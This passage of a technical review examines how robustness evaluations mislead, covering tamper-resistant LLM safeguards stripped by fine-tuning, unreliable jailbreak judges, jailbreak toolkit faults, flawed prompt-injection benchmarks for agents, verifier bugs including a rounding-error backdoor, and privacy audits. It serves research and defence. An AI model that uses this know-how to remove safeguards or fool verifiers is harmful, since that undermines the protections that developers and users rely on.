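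Reported robust accuracy is much higher for newer purifiers. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts an image towards a target, built by noising copies of the image at two or three levels and denoising them. A strongly noised copy supplies the overall structure and a lightly noised one the detail. The basic version had 88.27% robust accuracy in the main test, where the attack approximated the gradient with a single step, but 71.09% under AutoAttack with the full gradient on 128 images. A version that adds a learned model of adversarial changes kept 87.50%.

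They found a missing gradient in the evaluation of CLIPure, another purifier that adjusts the image repeatedly. The evaluation omitted the gradient through those adjustments, much as earlier code had omitted the guidance path. When they restored the missing gradient, CLIPure's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0%.

Wesego and Rooshenas also ran the smooth attack from *DiffBreak* on 64 images. A version of DiffPure kept 0%, which independently supports Kassis and colleagues' finding, and TARO with the learned model kept 90.10%. However, Wesego and Rooshenas were testing their own defence, and this test does not cover the attacks that Kassis and colleagues ran within the 8/255 budget under the any-of-ten rule. Wesego and Rooshenas's full-gradient test stayed within that budget but used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim, and also Li and colleagues, found weaker than PGD against randomised purifiers. PGD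 with the full gradient might therefore lower the 87.50%.

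## Language-model safeguards: data order, prompt format and scoring

The results for DiffPure depended on how evaluators computed the gradient and counted successes. Language-model safeguards are even harder to test, because an attacker may retrain the model instead of changing its input, and evaluators have to decide whether a free-text answer is harmful.

### What a durable safeguard claims

Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful requests. If they publish its weights, anyone can train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning), and a short run usually removes the refusals. A durable, or tamper-resistant, safeguard is meant to survive fine-tuning. Its designers claim that the model will stay safe after a stated kind and amount of fine-tuning, which limits what the attacker may do, as ε does for images.

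Rosati and colleagues published one such safeguard, RepNoise, in 2024. It trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers resemble random noise. They reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), mainly to keep models from giving out knowledge useful for weapons. TAR first scrambles the model's representations of hazardous text, much as RepNoise does. It then simulates short fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights θ to minimise

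$$\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $a(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack $a$. The first loss is low when the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text are close to random, and the second is low when the model keeps its general abilities. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two losses. The forget set is the text that the model should unlearn, and the retain set is the text that it should still handle well.

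Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Guessing gives 25%, and the undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scores 70.5% on the biosecurity questions. The first version of the paper claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

### Data order

Fine-tuning usually presents the examples in a random order set by a number called the seed. The RepNoise code had shuffling switched off and always generated the most likely next word, so every run gave the same result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) switched shuffling on, changed nothing else in the code, and repeated each attack with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates that Rosati and colleagues had tested, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as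 an undefended model after the same attack.

TAR gave a similar result. Its designers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, and the best run of each scored above 60%.

The original figures were genuine, and all fell within the range of the five new runs. But an attacker can try several seeds and keep the best result. If an attack works with 30% of seeds, a test with one seed misses it 70% of the time, while tests with five seeds all miss it only 17% of the time. Testing one fixed order can therefore overstate a safeguard's durability but never understate it, just as a weak attack can only overstate robust accuracy.

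TAR's code specified shuffling, but Qi and colleagues found that a library function for preparing the data could put the examples back into a fixed order or replace the user's seed with a default. This problem was not visible in the TAR code alone. They avoided it by shuffling the data before passing it to the library.

### Training code

Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks with a widely used training program from Hugging Face. The attacks became more consistent, and a model with RepNoise resisted them no better than an undefended one.

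A fault in the original RepNoise code may explain part of the difference. Training programs process several texts at once and pad the shorter ones to the same length. The loss should exclude this padding, but the RepNoise code computed it on every position, including the question and the padding. In a text with 100 positions of question, 100 of answer and 312 of padding, only about a fifth of the loss comes from the answer, which is the part the attacker wants the model to learn. This weakens the attack and makes the safeguard look stronger.

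The size of this effect is unknown. Qi and colleagues write that the two evaluations differed only in the training program, but according to their appendix, the new code also drew words at random when generating answers, while the old code took the most likely word each time.

Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the RepNoise test examples appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap makes the defence look more durable and the attack look more effective. They kept it in their main experiments so that their figures would be comparable with the original ones.

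In the attacks on TAR that failed, the gradients were extremely large in the first few steps and the loss jumped, probably because the oversized updates damaged the model. With a steadier training schedule, the loss did not jump and the attack succeeded consistently. TAR's apparent durability under the original schedules therefore seems to have come partly from unstable training, much as gradient masking makes an image classifier look robust.

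TAR's headline score was also an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one method. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported that two of the 28, which used a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, largely defeated the safeguard. As in DEEPSEC, averaging obscured how well the strongest attacks worked.

### Prompt format

A chat model is designed to take input in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that show where each message begins and ends. The standard WMDP test gives the model the question without this template. It then takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D has the highest probability of being the next token (a word or piece of a word).

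Tested this way, the first released TAR model scored about 25% before any attack, as if it had lost the knowledge. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the chat template, the score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. The model now replied in sentences, so people and, separately, GPT-4o read each reply and recorded which option the model had chosen.

They had changed the template and the way of reading the answer at the same time, and had also added a start-of-text marker that they had found to raise this model's score, so it is unclear how much the template alone contributed. The conclusion does not depend on that, because a model without the knowledge should score about 25% in any format. They counted unreadable replies as wrong, so the new score is more likely too low than too high.

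A low WMDP score can also mean that the model is damaged, since a model that writes nonsense will score about 25%, the same as one that has successfully forgotten the material. A second TAR model no longer scored higher with the chat template, but it often gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Its accuracy on a test of school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the TAR model on data unrelated to weapons restored much of its WMDP score, which suggests that the knowledge was still there.

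### The correction to TAR

In the current version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues describe two faults, the first of which was in the defence's training data. A large collection of instructions and answers in the retain set contained a significant amount of forget-set content, so they were training the model both to forget this material and to keep it. That probably explains why the knowledge reappeared in chat format. They cleaned the data and retrained the models with the same method and settings, and the weakness disappeared. The fault had made the first model less safe than the method should have made it, but this didn't show up under the standard prompt.

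The second fault was that the library overrode the seed, so every data order used in the tests had already occurred during TAR's training. This made the safeguard look more durable than it was.

With the seeds corrected, Tamirisa and colleagues ran one attack five times, for 1,000 steps each time. The attacker's loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, then varied between runs. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands. Most of their 26 attacks run for 500 steps, and each score is an average over three seeds.

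On the biosecurity questions, the retrained TAR model scores 28.1% before an attack and 35.2% on average after one. Four other methods score 61% to 66% after the same attacks. TAR still has a large advantage under the narrower claim, though it lowers accuracy on general questions by about 11 points. An average over seeds and attacks can hide an attack that works, and the paper acknowledges that protection varies for some kinds of fine-tuning.

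The results stop being steady at 500 steps, which is also the new limit. Qi and colleagues had asked designers to claim only what their tests support, and the revised paper does that. But its claim excludes 1,000-step attacks, which take only about twice as much compute as 500-step ones.

### Where such safeguards stand in 2026

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine attacks. They tried 40 settings of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result. They scored harm from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which rates how far an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74.

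TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88, for the undefended model, to 0.76. But before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on a general knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format. Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, each on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. TAR reduced average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

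These results do not settle TAR's main claim, because TamperBench measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, while TAR's original evaluation mostly tested whether the model had lost hazardous knowledge. That evaluation showed only a modest gain on refusals. TamperBench did not include RepNoise.

Hossain and colleagues discarded any attack that reduced the model's general accuracy by more than 10%. Without this limit, attacks would look more dangerous than they are, because the search would favour those that break the model, and a broken model can comply with every request yet be of little use. In one case, the most harmful setting cut general accuracy from 59% to 18%.

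The limit works less well for a model that is already damaged. Ten per cent of TAR's 18% is 1.8 points, or about ten of the test's 560 questions. A score can easily move that much by chance, so chance may have determined which attacks on TAR counted.

### How false successes add up

Keeping the best of many results also keeps any scoring errors that favour the attacker. Such tests usually produce too many answers for people to read, so a second language model, called a judge, decides whether each answer is harmful. The judge's errors favour the attacker when it marks a harmless answer as harmful, which is called a false positive.

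Most attacks on language models leave the weights alone and look for a prompt that gets past the refusals (a jailbreak). Many of them try a request repeatedly and count a success if the judge marks any of the answers as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ answers is

$$1-(1-f)^N .$$

With $f$ at 1%, the chance is 1% for one answer, 9.6% for ten, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000. An attack that never produced a harmful answer would have a reported success rate of 63% after 100 tries per request. An attack that really succeeded on 20% of requests would have a reported rate of 71%. The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If they cluster on a few requests, the overall rate rises more slowly.

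A model looks safer than it is when the judge marks harmful answers as safe (false negatives). In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's false-negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. When the answers were changed specifically to fool the judge, some judges marked every harmful answer as safe.

Repeated sampling mostly cancels out a judge's random false negatives, but false positives accumulate. A judge that misses a quarter of harmful answers at random will miss three in a row less than 2% of the time. But a judge that misreads a certain style may miss every answer in that style, in which case more samples will not help.

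### Checking the judges

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers that four models had given under five kinds of attack. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and 3 or more counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time, the average accuracy of four widely used judges was between 50% and 60%. One judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to undisguised requests. Making a judge stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem.

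"Coin flip" fairly describes the judges' accuracy only on this sample. To save labour, people labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had marked as harmful. That left out most plain refusals, which judges usually get right, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. The sample also contains few of the harmful answers that judges miss. It is still suitable for studying false successes, because only an answer marked as harmful can become one.

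The paper lists 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, reversing the percentages. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. If so, people found only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful.

To correct for such errors, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. For example, a 90% success rate with a precision of 20% becomes 18%. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that may try thousands of random variations of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

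Multiplying by precision suits a request with one flagged answer, but it can overcorrect when there are several. With a precision of 20% and five flagged answers, the chance that at least one is harmful is 67% if the errors are independent. Best-of-N produces many answers, so the correction may understate its success rate in particular. The same paper also calculates the chance that at least one of several flagged answers is harmful, and recommends collecting several per request instead of stopping at the first.

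Using several judges gave little protection against errors, because sometimes almost all of them agreed on a wrong verdict. The choice of requests also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognise explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

It is unclear how much these errors affect TamperBench, which also used StrongREJECT. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test fine-tuned models, and a model that no longer refuses may give openly harmful answers that are easier to judge.

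### Tokens and templates in jailbreak toolkits

Jailbreak research relies on shared toolkits, much as image research relies on attack libraries, and these toolkits also have faults. One is that an attack can produce a sequence of tokens that no user could send. Some attacks add a string of tokens to a request and improve it one token at a time. But users send text, which the software splits into tokens by fixed rules. If the search puts the token "hel" before "lo", the software may read the resulting text as the single token "hello".

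Most toolkits check whether any text could produce the added string of tokens by converting it to text and back. They check the string on its own, so they miss tokens that merge where it meets the rest of the conversation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolkit meant to correct such faults, describes a filter that checks the whole conversation at once. In 3,000 runs of one attack, the new filter rejected 56.4% of candidate strings, compared with 54.7% for an existing filter. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases the existing filter let through as many as 15% of candidates that no text could produce.

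A missed merge can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. If the evaluator feeds the tokens directly into the model, the attack gets credit for a success that no user could achieve, much like an image outside the perturbation budget. If the evaluator converts the tokens to text first, the attack may fail because its search produced a useless string.

A misplaced space token can also weaken an attack. Many attacks search for tokens that make a chosen opening of the answer more likely. If the code puts a space in the wrong place, the search targets an opening that the model would hardly ever write. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that this mistake could cut the success rate by 28%. *AdversariaLLM* also reports a gain of up to 28% from its corrections. Both figures come from the same attack on a version of Llama 2, so they may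 describe largely the same effect.

Beyer and colleagues also ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The setup in each later row of the table differs from the first row's in one way.

| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| Token filter from nanoGCG, a common attack program | 78% |
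| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A system message is a standing instruction that the software places before the user's text. Leaving it out lowered the attack success rate by 30 points, so a defence tested without it would look much stronger than one tested with it, even if neither had any effect. The smaller differences are less certain because common test sets contain only 100 to 500 requests. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the true rate could be between 42% and 58%.

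Generating answers in batches can also change the results. The usual software pads the shorter prompts in a batch, which should not affect the answers, but for one model only 19% of the batched answers matched those generated one at a time. *AdversariaLLM* raised that to 71%. The differences don't obviously push results in one direction, so they add noise and make results harder to reproduce.

Much of this evidence comes from one group. *AdversariaLLM*, *A Coin Flip for Safety* and the work by Beyer and colleagues came largely from researchers at the Technical University of Munich. The study of judges also used the AdversariaLLM toolkit to run its attacks. Qi and colleagues independently found similar faults in prompts and training code.

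### Prompt-injection benchmarks

Some language models work as agents, which use tools to read email, search the web or make payments. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. Benchmarks measure how often the agent follows these instructions (the attack success rate) and how often it still completes the user's task (utility).

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found faults in both measures. In some tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, the injected text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill it had to pay, so the agent could not complete the task even if it ignored the attacker. Some of the benchmark's checks for success were also too strict. One task asked the agent to send a summary to a colleague, and an agent that sent the right summary still failed if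 it also sent another message.

Both faults made agents look less useful under attack than they were. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected them, the utility of an undefended agent based on GPT-4o rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. The faults could also hide differences between defences, because an agent will fail an impossible task whichever defence it uses.

Strict scoring can also exaggerate how much a defence harms a model's performance on ordinary tests. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a way to train models against prompt injection, reports a manual check of 46 mathematics problems that the undefended model had solved and the defended one had apparently failed. Twelve of the defended model's answers were correct, but the scoring program had failed to extract them or had rejected their format. Only four contained a reasoning error. In most of the others, the model had switched to a different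 problem or not finished its answer, so the defence did harm performance.

The same paper's AgentDojo tests may favour the defence, because the defended model could process up to 32,768 tokens while the undefended model and an earlier defence could process only half as many. If any task was too long for the smaller limit, the comparison understated the utility of those two models.

A larger error affected Agent Security Bench, in which an agent chooses suitable tools for each part of a task. The benchmark then added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection, even if the agent had not chosen it, and counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The old figure mostly measured attacks by someone who can already control the agent's choice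 of tools, which is a different threat from hidden text.

The benchmark's utility score could be too high or too low. It checked only whether the agent had called the expected tools, so an agent that called every tool at every step got a perfect score. But a single call to the attacker's tool reduced the score to zero, even if the agent had also finished the user's task.

InjecAgent, a third benchmark, does not measure utility, so a defence can score well on it by stopping the agent from working. Bhagwatkar and colleagues saw this problem on another benchmark, where an injection detector reduced the attack success rate from 56% to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 47% to about 6%.

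Correcting these faults does not make the built-in attacks stronger. Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed a defence in which a language model rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions. It reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack to 0%. They then tried more deceptive injections on one part of AgentDojo, followed by attacks that adapted to the defence over ten rounds, and 30% succeeded.

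## Proven guarantees that faulty code does not keep

The evaluations so far measured robustness by running attacks, so their results depended on how good the attacks were. Some defences instead come with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. But the proof covers an algorithm, and the actual program may differ from it because of a bug or because computers round numbers.

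### What a verifier promises

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a classifier gives the right answer on every permitted version of an image. The two-pixel classifier from earlier has a lead of $2.55-5x_1+x_2$. The first pixel can't exceed 0.50 and the second can't fall below 0, so the lead is at least 2.55 − 2.50 + 0 = 0.05. This one calculation covers every permitted image, including those that no attack would test.

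Real networks have many layers. An incomplete verifier works through them in order, using the ranges from one layer to calculate ranges that must contain the values in the next. These ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the verifier sometimes reaches no verdict. A complete verifier, given enough time, always finds either a proof or a counterexample (a permitted image that the network misclassifies). One complete verifier, MIPVerify, turns the network into an optimisation problem and uses a general-purpose solver to find the smallest possible lead.

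The share of test images with a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof when a counterexample exists. An unsound verifier can make this bound too high, and nobody will notice unless someone finds a counterexample it ruled out.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but 64-bit ("double precision") arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. Near $10^{17}$, the numbers it can store are 16 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing and the order of a sum matters:

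$$(10^{17}+1)-10^{17}=0,\qquad (10^{17}-10^{17})+1=1 .$$

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network that exploits this effect. For some inputs, one of its neurons adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is a very large weight. The network adds the 1 last, so it gets the correct sum and outputs the first class. MIPVerify's solver can add the numbers in another order, which loses the 1 and puts every input in the second class. They tried 8,500 versions of the network with three solvers, and MIPVerify missed the counterexamples every time.

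A weight that large is easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers and ω = $2^{54}$, the weights average only about 6.5, and more than 90% of such networks still fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers. The trick can also hide a backdoor in an ordinary digit classifier. The altered classifier passes verification just as the original did, but brightening the top left pixel makes it behave however the attacker has chosen. Very small changes to the weights stop this attack, though the team expects that other attacks are possible.

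That attack needs a malicious designer, but rounding can also invalidate proofs about normally trained networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) dimmed images until MIPVerify could only just certify them. For each image, they took the permitted version on which the correct answer had the smallest lead and made tiny random changes to it, keeping those that reduced the lead further. They tested 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, running the networks with five standard routines for the same calculation. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. One fast routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

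Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so their result does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false. The effect on the share of ordinary test images with a valid proof is probably small. But an attacker who can choose the image can also look for borderline ones.

Incomplete verifiers have some protection from rounding errors because the ranges they compute are wider than necessary. One such verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. However, Jia and Rinard designed a network for which CROWN's proof was wrong too. They also reject verifying a budget of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because the rounding error may exceed this margin. A safer method is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The ranges must also allow for rounding in the network as people run it, which depends on the hardware and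 the software library.

Jin and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar remedy in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. They found adversarial examples within the certified distance for linear classifiers and for a neural network checked with a prominent verifier. Some were still within that distance when the researchers measured the perturbation exactly, so rounding in the measurement could not explain them all.

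Jin and colleagues' attack on randomised smoothing is less certain. This defence classifies many noisy copies of an image and chooses the most common answer. A theorem gives a distance within which that answer cannot change, but it applies to exact probabilities, which a program can only estimate from a sample. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2022) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the attack and suggests that Jin and colleagues may not have checked whether the true majority had changed or only the vote in one sample. If two classes are almost tied, the sampled vote can change by chance without any rounding error. The paper still proposes a protection against rounding errors in randomised smoothing.

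Another approach is to verify the network's program code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on 912 such programs with known answers. After 15 minutes per program, most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong. Most errors were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, wrongly reported programs as safe at a rate of around 17%.

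### Planted counterexamples

Bugs in verifiers are hard to find because usually nobody knows the right answer to a difficult case. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set built on vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

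In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created cases with known answers for testing verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that were not found by AutoAttack or by a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness for any of these cases must be wrong.

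They tested four verifiers and found false proofs from three. The ranges in the table cover two search methods.

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 7–10 of 20 | Bug in a shared library, since fixed |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 4–10 of 20 | Same bug, since fixed |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh units | 10 of 18 | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 | Unknown |

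Average pooling slides a small window across an image and averages the values inside it. The code in the shared library, auto_LiRPA, was written as if the window always moved by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library calculated wrong ranges without raising an error. Two verifiers that used the library could produce the same false proof, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how Marabou worked with an outside solver, but did not find the cause.

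Neither PyRAT, the fourth verifier, nor the 2024 version of Marabou reported any false proofs, but neither could process the vision transformers. PyRAT also found none of the planted counterexamples, so its lack of false proofs means only that it left these cases undecided.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes a simpler bug in an unnamed open-source verifier. To prove that an image is robust, a verifier must rule out every wrong class. One routine seems to have worked like this:

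```
for each wrong class j:
    status = search for a counterexample of class j
return status                 # only the last result
```

If the routine found a counterexample for the second class but none for the last, it could report that no counterexample existed. PGD code that returns only its last image makes much the same mistake, but the result there is a failed attack rather than a false proof.

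SoundnessBench joined the annual verification competition in 2025. All its tasks had counterexamples that year, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), so any reported proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 version also included tasks with valid proofs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this version and α,β-CROWN received one. Over the whole main track, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, 86 of them on one set of language tasks. α,β-CROWN won the track with one penalty and 3,164 solved tasks.

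Tools lose points for false proofs, and also for reporting a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Five of the 13 tools received no penalties in the main track, including Vibecheck, which came second and was "vibe-coded" (an AI model wrote it from its developers' instructions). These five tools may still have reported false proofs, since the organisers usually learn of one only when another tool finds a counterexample.

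The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted range, so a proof for the exact range and a counterexample just beyond it could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to lie exactly within the range. If the network's output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't refute another tool's proof. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to supply proofs that a separate program can check. This would catch many bugs in verifiers, but not a difference between the network the verifier analysed and the one people run.

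### Auditing differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record in its training data. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset with one record added. Training involves random choices, so each dataset can produce many different models. A training method $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D')\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S]+\delta ,$$

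and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. This ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the perturbation budget. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions.

An audit tests the limit with an attack that guesses whether a model's training data included the extra record. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with the record for which the attack guesses "yes". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of "yes" guesses among models trained without it. If $S$ is the set of models that get a "yes", the definition gives

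$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}},$$

or roughly ln(TPR/FPR) when δ is negligible. A privacy proof sets an upper bound on ε and an audit sets a lower bound. If a sound audit gives a lower bound above the proven upper bound, there must be an error in the proof or the code.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, found such a conflict in the public code for a method called backpropagation clipping. The code trained an MNIST classifier to 98.9% accuracy with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of $10^{-5}$. They made the extra record by mislabelling a digit and adding a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They then trained 100,000 models with this record and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained on the record if its loss on that record was below 2.64.

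The attack guessed "yes" for 4,922 models trained with the record and 174 trained without it, so the simple estimate of ε is ln(4,922/174), or 3.34. To allow for chance, Tramèr and colleagues used a TPR of at least 4,491 per 100,000 and an FPR of at most 274:

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{0.04491-0.00001}{0.00274}\approx 2.796 .$$

They therefore reported with a confidence of $1-10^{-10}$ that ε was above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value. If the claim had been true, there would have been at most about 216 true positives for 174 false positives.

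### A sensitivity 4,096 times too small

Backpropagation clipping caps each example's effect on the gradient and then adds random noise. The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, the largest effect one example can have. The code averaged the loss over batches of 4,096 examples, which divided each example's contribution by 4,096. It applied the cap only after this division, so a single example could still contribute the full cap, $C$. But the code set the sensitivity to $C/4096$, as if the division came after the cap, so it added only 1/4096 of the required noise.

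A simple check exposes this error. If each of $B$ examples can contribute at most $s$, their total contribution cannot exceed $Bs$. The gradients in the original code exceeded this limit, but stayed within it once Tramèr and colleagues set the sensitivity to $C$. Stevens and colleagues, who had written the code, accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to match their theory. The correct amount of noise made the model considerably less accurate, so the bug had also exaggerated how accurate a private model could be. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

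An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because a differential privacy guarantee covers every possible record and attack, and an audit tries only a few. Tramèr and colleagues chose their digit from 25 candidates. If the attack had failed on that digit, another record or a better attack might still have succeeded.

Audits can also require a lot of computation. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed ε with 99% confidence. Training a large model 1,000 times is rarely practical, so some auditors train it once on a random subset of known records and then guess which records were in the subset. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines why this method's lower bound on ε can fall short of the true value. An audit can miss a bug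 that raises ε above the claimed value if the audit's lower bound stays below that value.

Looking inside a program can reveal bugs that are hard to detect from its output. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes this kind of audit for software that chains several private steps together. Most existing audit tools check only a program's inputs and outputs, which works less well for such chains. The aim is a "privacy debugger" that developers can use during ordinary software development.

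## What happens when a broken defence is patched

When someone shows that a defence is weaker than its designers reported, the designers may make their published claim more accurate, or they may replace the defence with a new one that nobody has tested properly.

### Ways to respond to a break

Designers can correct the code and publish the lower figure. Stevens and colleagues took the first step towards this with backpropagation clipping by adding the noise their theory required. Such a correction leaves the method intact but invalidates the original claim about its performance.

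Designers can respond to an attack by narrowing their claim and leaving the defence unchanged. TAR's designers did this when they reduced the number of fine-tuning steps they said it could resist from thousands to hundreds. Designers can also keep both the defence and the claim unchanged and dispute the attack, arguing that the attacker ignored the threat model or measured success badly. The reliability of the original figure then depends on how sound that argument is.

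Designers may also respond by changing the defence itself. They may retune it by choosing a different setting, such as more noise, retrain it on better data, or add a component, as Diallo and Patras did when they added rounding to Sabre.

A patched defence is a new defence if its output can differ for any input. Correcting a sign in the attack code changes no outputs, so the designers only need to rerun the attack. Changing a threshold, the weights or a filter does change some outputs, so earlier results describe only the old version. Images that fooled the old version still give an upper bound on the new version's robust accuracy, but usually a loose one, because they were made to fool the old version. Evaluators can often rerun the old attack unchanged after a retuning, but a new component usually requires a new attack because it may block the gradient that the old attack followed.

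### Why patches bring new errors

Designers usually build a patch against the one attack they know about. The two-pixel classifier from the first section had a lead of $2.4-5x_1+x_2$, and PGD ended at (0.50, 0.00), where the lead was −0.10. Suppose the designer adds a rule that rejects any image whose first pixel is exactly 0.50. PGD still ends at the same point, but the rule now rejects that image, so measured robustness returns to 100%. However, (0.49, 0.00) is also within the budget, and the lead there is −0.05, so the classifier still misclassifies an image that the rule accepts.

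Many patches also add a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding, rejection or random sampling. A designer who tries one change after another until the attack fails is likely to end up with a step like this, because disrupting the attack's search for adversarial examples is much easier than removing them all.

Designers also tend to stop looking for flaws once measured robustness recovers. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, points out that someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try seriously to break it, since success would leave them with a negative result that is hard to publish. Strong attacks also take time to develop, and reviewers seldom insist on them. Carlini does not accuse anyone of deliberately testing badly.

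### How many recoveries are real

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose researchers patch 1,000 broken defences. Only 5% of the patches truly work, and the designers' tests wrongly pass 20% of the rest. Then 50 patches work and another 190 only appear to, so 240 defences seem to have recovered. Just 50 of those 240 recoveries, or 21%, are real. If $p$ is the share of patches that work and $q$ is the share of the others that pass by mistake, the share of apparent recoveries that are real is

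$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}.$$

The calculation assumes that a patch either works or doesn't, that every worthless patch has the same chance of passing, and that a patch that works always passes. The last assumption is safe if the attack code stays within the budget and the scoring is correct. The result depends heavily on both rates:

| Patches that truly work | 5% of the others pass | 20% of the others pass | 50% of the others pass |
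|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| 5% | 51% | 21% | 10% |
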